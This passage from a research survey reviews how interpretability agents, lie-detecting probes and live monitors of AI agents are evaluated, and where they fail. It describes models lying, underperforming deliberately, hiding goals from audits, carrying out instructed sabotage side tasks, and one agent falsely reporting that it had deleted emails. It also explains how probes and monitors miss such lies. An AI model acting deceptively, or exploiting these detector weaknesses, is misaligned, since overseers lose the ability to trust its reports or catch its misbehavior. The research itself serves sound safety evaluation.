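| Objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

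The later-year task is even easier. The model is given a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and must complete it with a later year. All eight heads in the circuit find the starting year and all four MLP blocks do the comparison, so an agent could get a perfect score just by telling the heads from the MLP blocks.

### Memorized and guessed answers

Claude's training data also included some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without giving it any tools, it cited the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. The answer they print puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right group and adds two wrong entries, so Claude could have scored close to 90% without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

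This would have been easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognizing the task while it worked, mostly used its own wording, and still made mistakes. But one explanation from the single-pass system used the published term "name mover."

Withholding the list of heads would not have fixed the problem, because Claude could have recited most of it. A test can look end-to-end even though the detector learned in training where the evidence is. The same could happen with a well-known software flaw, or with a planted behavior that has been described publicly, once models have trained on the write-ups.

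Claude could also guess how a circuit works. It said it did not recognize the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but when asked how such a circuit would work, it gave an outline broadly consistent with the published one. It was much less accurate about location, suggesting that the heads that retrieve the answer would typically be in layers 8 to 11, while the experts had found them in layers 14 to 29. Nobody had told Claude which model the question was about, so this was hardly a fair test of localization. Still, the researchers gave the agent the locations of the components, which left it to supply the kind of explanation Claude could guess.

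### Doubtful reference answers and unscored reasoning

The experts' explanations serve as the reference standard, and some of them are doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M is supposed to attend to the previous word, but on 150 samples of general text it gave that word the most weight only 42% of the time. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 heads are supposed to fetch the right object. Haklay and colleagues checked them on 500 examples, and by their figures only 12 gave the right object the most weight more than half the time. The other 28 may still contribute, since each prompt contains several objects, but the description does not fit all 40 heads equally well.

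Errors like these can lower the score of an agent that investigates carefully and reports what it finds, while one that remembers the published label gets full credit for repeating the mistake.

The scores also don't measure how the agent reached its answer. In one run, the agent tested a name mover head on sentences about companies instead of people to find out whether the head depended on human names, a test the single-pass system could not have run.

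### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the results of its tools:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The noise level α ranges from 0, where the evidence is intact, to 1, where it is meaningless. Both systems did almost as well as before at moderate noise levels, but much worse once α passed 0.7.

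The first half of this finding may have occurred because Claude relied on memory, or because it could still read the evidence through the noise. For example, if a head gives 80% of its weight to the right name, then at α = 0.5 about 40% stays on that name and another 40% lands on a random word. If the scrambling differs from prompt to prompt, the random word changes but the right name keeps getting high weight, so an attentive reader of ten prompts could still identify it.

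The drop at high noise shows that the agent was not answering from memory alone. But the agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. An agent that knew the answer and followed those instructions would also do worse as the results became meaningless. The experiment therefore can't establish how much memory contributed when the evidence was clean.

### A score based on swapping heads

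Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, replacing one's weights with the other's should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they separately swap the weights that determine what a head attends to and the weights that determine what it copies. They use the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads.

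A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head, with a as its average distance to its own group and b as its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means a head is closer to another group than to its own. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, depending on the task. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' grouping.

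The score separates expert groupings from random ones, but it is a rough guide, and Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, its ranking of the agent's groupings matched the experts' fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74). On the same task in Pythia-160M, there was almost no agreement (0.03). The method as implemented applies only to attention heads, so the results leave out the later-year task. It also scores only the groupings, not the explanations, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them punctuation detectors would lose no points. An agent could still earn the experts' score by reciting the published groups from memory.

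### Circuits that no paper had described

Another way to keep agents from relying on memory is to test them on unfamiliar circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 small models, each trained to follow a short program. One computes what fraction of the letters so far are x's. The researchers know from the program what every part does. They left out name completion because agents might remember it. They too supply the circuit, and they state that their results measure explanation and not end-to-end discovery.

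The best of four models chose the right role out of five for 79% of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Written descriptions of the parts were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. These circuits are much simpler than the published ones, averaging fewer than two parts.

Khan and colleagues examined the agents' methods as well as their answers. They gave Claude Code 31 of the tasks without a prescribed procedure. It tested its explanation by changing something inside the model in only 15 of them. In 12 it only observed the model, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as an agent required to propose and test hypotheses, so the two would have received the same score if judged on that final description.

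Results on the small models also did not predict results on a larger, naturally trained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but on a ten-part arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B it described one part correctly and seven wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. One circuit is weak evidence, but a gap that large suggests the small models are an unrepresentative sample.

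### Whether automated localization works

Given recent progress in automated circuit discovery, Haklay and colleagues assume that the relevant components are known. This assumption is reasonable for name completion but weaker for other tasks.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores localization mainly by faithfulness. It keeps a proposed circuit intact, replaces the signals everywhere else with signals from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes and reports how far the result is from the full model's behavior, with 0 as the best score. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, the best method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75. On the harder set of school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits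 scored 0.74.

Faithfulness does not directly show whether a method found the right parts, so Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best method distinguished the circuit's connections from the rest with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Even with an AUROC of 0.81, most of the connections a method selects can be wrong. Suppose 3% of the connections belong to the circuit and the scores inside and outside it follow bell curves of equal width. If a threshold selected 80% of the circuit's connections, only about 7% of all the connections it selected would belong to the circuit.

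The two measures can also conflict. Patching every connection individually gave the 0.02 on name completion, but its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the method ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. It was too slow to run on larger models.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a follow-up competition with eight methods from three teams. Some of these slightly outperformed the earlier methods by combining several methods or discarding unstable connections. The results tables have no entries for the new methods on the known circuit or on the harder science questions.

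*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the scoring itself by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same automated method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score gave the higher rating to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. The likely cause is that scoring replaces signals from outside the circuit, so the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the whole model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. A better search algorithm can't solve this problem if the score still ranks the better circuit lower.

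The choice of method also affects which parts a circuit includes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two automated methods on six tasks in five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), as if two 20-part circuits had seven or eight parts in common. One of the methods found more similar circuits for two different tasks, with an overlap of 0.56. With that method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Many of the parts it selected were evidently ones the model uses for almost everything.

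Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were less specific to their tasks than circuits made of individual neurons, though the neuron circuits varied a great deal from one example to the next. An auditor who located a "deception circuit" made of heads and MLP blocks might therefore have found general-purpose components that honest answers also need.

### Finding a harmful mechanism

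Explaining a known circuit falls short of detecting misbehavior. Completing names and comparing years are harmless tasks, and the researchers knew in advance what behavior they were explaining. Using the localization methods also requires this knowledge, because they start from prompts that produce the behavior and matching prompts that change it. An auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't have these prompts.

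The same difficulty arises when the mechanism is harmful. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes locating and removing the parts of a model that implement a planted backdoor, with little damage to the model's other abilities. But the method requires matched prompts and knowledge of the backdoor's trigger, which the paper calls "unrealistic in many cases."

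Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to a real search in *Pando*. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case lists ten facts, one to four of which affect the decision. In a third of the models, the decision is whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging is off or oversight is low. An AI system sees ten cases and the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and must predict the decisions in other cases without being told which facts matter.

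Some models had learned to explain their rule honestly, and asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. Others gave no explanation or a false one, as a deceptive model might. For those, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Because the training method was the same throughout, the experiment shows fairly clearly that some apparent successes of interpretability tools could come from models that would have revealed their rule if asked.

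Even so, *Pando* is much easier than searching a model for an unknown fault. The prompt lists all the possible facts, and there are only 385 possible sets of one to four. The test includes no models without a hidden rule. The system also doesn't choose its own experiments or have to identify any internal part of the model. The audits of models with planted behaviors are more open-ended, and some give the agent interpretability tools, but the agent only has to name the behavior, not the mechanism behind it.

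Skipping localization does the most harm when an audit finds nothing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. If such a circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team was certain to recognize it if they examined it, the search had a sensitivity of 30%. Someone who initially put the chance of such a circuit at 10% should lower that estimate only to about 7%.

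## Lie detectors tested on instructed lies and ordinary chat

Researchers don't need to identify the components that produce a model's lies to detect those lies from its activations. If the activations follow a recognizable pattern whenever the model says something it believes to be false, a probe may be able to detect that pattern. The probe's measured accuracy depends heavily on which lies and honest answers researchers choose for the test.

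### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a weighted sum. For a token whose activations in one layer are h₁ to h_d, it calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

To find the weights w and the constant b, researchers run the model on examples labeled honest or dishonest. They convert each score to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. They then choose a threshold and count any answer that scores above it as a lie.

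In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published an influential test of such a probe, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained it on true scientific statements, placing each one once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction differed between the honest and dishonest examples. The test scenarios were more elaborate. In one, a simulated trading bot that has traded on inside information must answer its manager's questions about the trade.

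The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate, measured on ordinary chat that had nothing to do with deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on a set of role-play scenarios, down from 96%.

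The probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code mistakenly pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose 95 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each and score low, while five have 10 tokens each and score high. The high-scoring tokens are 50 out of 19,050, or 0.3%, so the pooled threshold falls below their scores. The probe then flags all five short replies, a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%.

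### Honest answers on tense subjects

Even a correctly calculated threshold guarantees a 1% false alarm rate only for answers like those used to set it. Honest answers about a fraud investigation or a hidden safety defect might score higher than honest answers about pasta. In the invented example below, scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers | Average score | Flagged at threshold 2.33 | Flagged at threshold 3.83 |
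|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary chat | 0 | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| Honest, tense subjects | 1.5 | 20% | 1% |
| Lies | 4 | 95% | 57% |

A tester who sets the threshold on ordinary chat would choose 2.33 and report 95% sensitivity at 1% false alarms. On tense subjects, the same threshold flags one honest answer in five. Reducing that to 1% requires a threshold of 3.83, at which the probe misses 43% of lies. The AUROC barely reflects this problem, since it is 0.998 against ordinary chat and still 0.96 against honest answers on tense subjects.

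A small share of tense honest answers can roughly halve the predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, the lower threshold catches 95 of the lies. If all the honest answers are ordinary, it also raises 99 false alarms, so 49% of its flags are right. If a tenth of the honest answers are tense, the false alarms rise to about 290 and 25% of its flags are right.

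AUROC can also change sharply with the choice of innocent cases, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer factual questions in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and again as a normal assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, a replica of Goldowsky-Dill's probe separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But all the false answers followed an in-character prompt and all the true ones followed the standard prompt, so a probe could have got a perfect score just by recognizing the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the in-character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe designed by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

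The second test is also artificial, because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely say the Earth is round. The probes may have reacted to how unlikely or disobedient the true answer was. To check, von Klinski and colleagues gave the model sums such as 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer that ignored this instruction with a wrong answer that obeyed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. A new probe, trained partly on cases where obeying meant answering wrongly, reached 0.976 with the shared in-character prompt.

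Detectors that read only text can pick up similar shortcuts. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested one on models that deliberately underperform. The detector had learned to tell the models apart, so it caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and dishonest answers came from the same model.

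### The kinds of lie in Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the outside world or the model itself. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran seven kinds of probe on four of the settings in Liars' Bench. The table gives their results for a plain linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, first with activations from an early layer and then from a later one. For these results, the probe flagged an answer if it put the probability of a lie above 0.5.

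| Setting | The lie | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Told to deceive, the model gets a known fact wrong | Not tested | Not tested |
| Convincing game | Told to persuade the user, it makes a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76, 0.84 | 91%, 99% |
| Gender secret | Trained to keep the user's gender secret, it denies knowing it | 0.40, 0.56 | 8%, 10% |
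| Harm pressure, choice | It changes a multiple-choice answer when the context is harmful | 0.64, 0.31 | 96%, 76% |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | It denies knowing something dangerous | 0.14, 0.13 | 1%, 0% |
| Soft trigger | Trained to underperform when certain phrases appear, it gives wrong answers | Not tested | Not tested |

The definition of instructed deception comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which used the same collection.

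The probe did well only in the convincing game, where the model has instructions to persuade the user of something false. Its AUROC there was 0.76. On denials of dangerous knowledge, it usually scored honest answers above lies, and its AUROC was 0.14. Reversing the scores would raise the second AUROC to 0.86 but lower the first to 0.24, and a user would not know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

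The 76% sensitivity under harm pressure is also misleading, because the detector must have flagged roughly 60% or more of the honest answers too. Every flagged lie scores higher than every unflagged honest answer, but only 31% of all pairs of a lie and an honest answer were in the right order. No more than about 41% of the honest answers (0.31 / 0.76) can therefore have gone unflagged.

More complex probes did not solve the problem. The six probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on data from outside these settings had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48, averaged over the four settings and both layers. A seventh, trained on half of each setting's examples, averaged 0.93. The activations therefore differ between lies and honest answers within a setting, though a probe trained there may also learn incidental differences.

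Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, where they trained models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on one kind of pretended inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. They concluded that the detectors had learned surface features of each setting.

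The labels in these datasets are uncertain. Cooney and colleagues used a second model to relabel Llama's answers in the multiple-choice setting of Liars' Bench. The new labels differed from the originals for 13% of the answers labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies, often because the answer key seemed to be wrong. If the new labels were all correct, a perfect lie detector would flag only 66% of the answers originally labeled as lies.

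### What makes a false answer deceptive

Better answer keys would not be enough to label every answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers need evidence of what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

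We usually know an animal's goal and can infer its belief from its action. A hungry dog that goes to a cupboard probably believes there is food inside. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only action is the statement whose honesty we are trying to judge.

Smith and colleagues give three reasons why a false answer might not be strategic. One is that it may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without having any idea what its owner thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have a similar habit. To tell a reflex from strategic deception, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior changes as a deceiver's would.

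The model may also be playing a part. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial like a scene in a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. It may not have intended to mislead the person who wrote the prompt.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, whereas telling it to stop role-playing nearly always ended performances like the secret agent's. Gemini might therefore believe it is Qwen when it says so, and a detector would then be right not to flag the statement as a lie.

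Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for any statement that the model believes is false. This makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They can also use the model's written reasoning as the reference standard, which works for many current models but cannot test whether a detector catches lies that the model never writes about. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but argue that nobody has the examples needed to check.

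The distinction matters less for some purposes. Von Klinski and colleagues count in-character falsehoods as lies because they can mislead users whatever their cause. Cooney and colleagues note that a detector of general misbehavior could still give auditors useful leads. Stronger claims, such as that a model has no hidden goal, depend much more on correct labels.

### Lies that nobody requested

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares instructed lies with spontaneous ones. Its detector ranked an instructed lie above a truthful answer to the same example 90% to 100% of the time, but did so for spontaneous lies only 53% to 72% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% of those from a model with 70 billion.

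An overall sensitivity figure could easily hide this, because spontaneous lies made up only 9% of the smaller model's lies and 4% of the larger one's. If the detector caught 95% of instructed lies, its overall sensitivity would be 87% on the smaller model and 91% on the larger one, even though it almost never caught the larger model's spontaneous lies. This is spectrum bias again, although the paper cautions that the missed lies were subtle, so the detector may not have missed them only because they were uninstructed.

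Cooney and colleagues tested lies from 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on these. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. If the probe's scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so the threshold set on ordinary chat probably accounts for some of the loss.

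Training also doesn't fully explain the same probe's failures, because its balanced accuracy was still 0.50 when a prompt told an untrained model to hide the user's gender. Its AUROC was 0.68, so it could only weakly distinguish these lies from honest answers. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is more likely to explain its failures on the trained models.

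Better probes have since recovered much of the lost accuracy. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 examples, most of which contradict or confirm something stated earlier in the same conversation. They tested their probes on eight models with hidden goals, including seven models from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and the lowest was 0.63. A simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit lying with how likely it is to deny it, had about the same median AUROC.

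The eighth model steered business customers toward a particular cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, at a 2% false alarm rate. The model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. An audit using only free accounts would probably miss the goal.

### Probes on agents at work

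Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents using software tools. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of simulated workplaces, slightly ahead of the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

The sabotage in these tests was still instructed, and the researchers pointed the probe toward what it should detect. After each step, they added a question and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In the second set of tests, they asked whether the agent had acted toward a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long sessions. A company could ask the same question after every step, but the results provide little evidence about how well the probe detects other kinds of misbehavior.

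Their reported sensitivities are measured at a false alarm rate of 1% per step, with the threshold set on the test's own innocent steps. If errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false alarm in 39% of innocent 50-step sessions. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

*AgentDecept*, a benchmark by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), contains less contrived deception. Agents carry out everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and run into obstacles or conflicting demands. One agent, which had not been instructed to lie, ran out of search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email. The researchers fed the transcripts through a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations, rather than on those of the agent that lied.

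The probe's AUROC for false claims was 0.979, but at a 1% false alarm rate per neutral turn it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%. These per-turn rates don't measure how many innocent runs the probe would flag, but the AUROC limits that number. With an AUROC of 0.979, an innocent run can score higher than a deceptive one in at most 2.1% of pairs. Every flagged innocent run scores higher than every missed deceptive run, so at the strictest threshold, where the probe missed 81% of deceptive runs, it flagged at most about 3% of innocent ones.

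The tests differ in how much they ask the probe to search and in how they combine its scores.

| Test | Material the probe judges | How it produces one score |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, as run by Cooney and colleagues | One chosen reply | Average over the reply's tokens |
| "Did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues | One chosen reply and a follow-up question | Activations at the yes-or-no answer |
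| Moustafa and colleagues, plain linear probe | One chosen reply | Activations averaged before scoring |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agent tests | Each step, with a follow-up question | Difference between "Yes" and "No" |
| Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDecept* | The agent's words across a whole run | Highest token score |

Averaging works well when the entire reply is a lie, as in most short tests, but it can hide a brief lie in a long reply, just as Petri's average scores hid two of the saboteurs. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms on long runs.

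The threshold is hard to set correctly with any of these methods. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or other tool result, rather than whether it is lying. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. Other monitors in the same test were set for 10% false alarms but had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao made the test deliberately demanding by counting alarms over ten attempts at each task.

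Gao also gives the smallest number m of independent innocent cases needed to be confident that the false alarm rate is below α, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a 5% false alarm rate requires 59 innocent cases and a 1% rate requires 299. If the rate is per session, each case must be a whole session. The cases must also resemble the sessions in which the detector will be used. Researchers can collect thousands of ordinary chats with little effort, which helps explain why they use them.

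### Comparing methods on artificial cases

Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their instructed lies may be sincere role-play, and they use that test mainly to compare and improve detectors. If easy cases raise every detector's score, the better detector may still score higher. Shared test cases also let many groups work on the same problem. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors and competed on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

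Artificial tests are especially useful for changing one thing at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues increased their training set from about 3,000 examples to 153,000 and tested each version on the same agent sessions. Accuracy kept improving up to the full set, which is good evidence that more training data of the same kinds helps, even if the final AUROC would be lower on real agents.

The ranking of detectors can change along with their scores. On instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, behind Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe and a method that asks the model unrelated questions, both at 0.85. On the models with planted behaviors, the "Did you lie?" probe scored highest at 0.65, while the other two scored 0.52 and 0.50. In von Klinski and colleagues' first test, it scored almost the same as a probe trained on pairs of true and false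 replies to the same prompt, at 0.901 and 0.906. With the shared in-character prompt, the other probe scored 0.901, while the "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328.

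## Live monitoring where only flagged cases are reviewed

Researchers who build a test usually know which cases contain misbehavior before they run the detector. A company that monitors its own agents has to find out afterwards by having people read the sessions. They can't read millions of sessions, so they read mainly the ones the monitor flagged. Misbehavior that the monitor misses therefore rarely enters the company's records, and sensitivity calculated from those records will be too high.

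OpenAI described a system of this kind in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months from the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, analyzed each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls. It assigned each session a category and a severity level, and people investigated the suspicious cases. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups.

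About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing for weaknesses. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which is meant for rarer and more serious behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehavior in real traffic.

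### Agreement with employee reports

If employees' reports were a random sample of all misbehavior, the share that the monitor flagged would be a fair estimate of its sensitivity. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging some fish and seeing what share of a second catch has tags. That method fails if the same fish are easy to catch both times, and the monitor's sensitivity would likewise be overestimated if employees mostly reported the cases that are easiest for it to flag.

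Checking a monitor against the misbehavior employees report probably overstates its sensitivity. An employee is more likely to notice an agent deleting a folder than one weakening a test, and the deletion may well be easier for the monitor to catch too. Suppose agents misbehave blatantly in 100 sessions and subtly in 900, and the monitor catches all the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 19%. If employees report 20 cases, all blatant, the monitor will have flagged every one, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

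Twenty reports would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample, because a monitor that misses 14% of cases would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The comparison is still useful, because a monitor that missed cases employees happened to notice would plainly be inadequate. The cases only the monitor caught also show that employees overlook some misbehavior, but they don't show how much is missed by both the monitor and employees.

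The lack of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor catches such cases. Suppose it catches each one independently. With a 90% chance of catching each case, it would miss two out of two only 1% of the time. With a 25% chance, it would miss ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

### Verification bias and its correction

Doctors have the same difficulty when they do a biopsy on most patients with a positive test but few with a negative one, because the patients examined are then not a fair sample of those tested. Elie and Coste avoided this in their study of cervical smears, because every woman had a colposcopy whatever her smear result.

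For a monitor, let v₁ be the share of flagged sessions that people check, v₀ the share of unflagged sessions they check, and Se the true sensitivity. If they count only the guilty sessions they have checked, they will calculate:

naive sensitivity = Se × v₁ / (Se × v₁ + (1 − Se) × v₀)

If reviewers check only flagged sessions, the measured catch rate is 100% for any monitor that catches any misbehavior. If they check equal shares of flagged and unflagged sessions, the measured rate is correct. If they check every flagged session and 1% of the others, a monitor that catches half of all misbehavior will appear to catch 99%.

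Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It estimates the share of guilty cases separately among flagged and unflagged cases, then scales each estimate up to the size of its group:

corrected sensitivity = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

N₁ and N₀ are the total numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of human-checked sessions in each group that were found to contain misbehavior.

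This works only if the checked sessions in each group are as likely to be guilty as the unchecked ones. By Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | verdict, checked) = P(guilty | verdict) × P(checked | verdict, guilty) / P(checked | verdict)

If the choice of sessions to check depends only on the monitor's verdict, guilty sessions are as likely to be checked as others with the same verdict, so the last two probabilities are equal and cancel out. If the choice also depends on recorded facts, such as the session's length or the team that ran it, analysts estimate the number of guilty sessions separately for each combination of verdict and recorded facts, then add up the results.

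In the following invented example, a monitor reads a million sessions. People check every session it flags and a random sample of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Sessions checked | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Guilty among those checked | 300 | 3 |
| Estimated guilty in the whole group | 300 | 999 |

The naive sensitivity is 300/303, or 99%. But each unflagged session in the sample represents 333 sessions, so the three with misbehavior represent 999. The corrected sensitivity is 300/(300 + 999), or 23%.

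Selective checking makes specificity look lower than it is. Of the 3,697 innocent sessions that people checked, the monitor had left 2,997 unflagged, which gives an apparent specificity of 81%, but the corrected figure is 99.93%. The predictive value is 30% and needs no correction, because people checked every flagged session.

### Why rare misses leave a wide range

The 23% estimate depends on just three guilty sessions in the sample. With two, the estimate would be 31%, and with five it would be 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 guilty sessions per sample of 3,000. Scaled up, that means between about 206 and 2,920 misses among the unflagged sessions, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 59%.

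The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many guilty sessions reviewers find, and they find few when misses are rare. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, they would need to find about 96 guilty sessions. At one guilty session per thousand, they would have to read about 96,000 sessions, taking 8,000 hours at five minutes each. The range for sensitivity would then be about 20% to 27%.

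A clean sample would also leave a lot of doubt. If reviewers found no guilty sessions among the 3,000, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, but up to one in a thousand unflagged sessions could still be guilty, so the sensitivity could be as low as 23%. In a system with 30 million sessions, there could be up to about 30,000 misses despite the same clean sample. To show that there were fewer than 1,000, reviewers would need a clean random sample of about 90,000 sessions.

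Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on sessions the monitor scored just below its threshold. Suppose 10,000 unflagged sessions fall in that band and 800 of them are guilty, while the other 989,000 unflagged sessions include only 199 guilty ones. Reviewers who check 1,500 random sessions from each group will find about 120 guilty ones in the band and most likely none in the other group. Because each session's score is recorded, they can correct for the uneven sampling.

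In this example, the top of the range for sensitivity falls from 59% to about 31%, but the bottom stays at about 10%. Even if reviewers find no misbehavior in a sample of 1,500 low-scoring sessions, the full set of low-scoring sessions could still contain nearly 2,000 misses. Sampling near the threshold finds near misses efficiently, but it reveals little about misbehavior that the monitor rates as completely harmless.

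### When the checks themselves mislead

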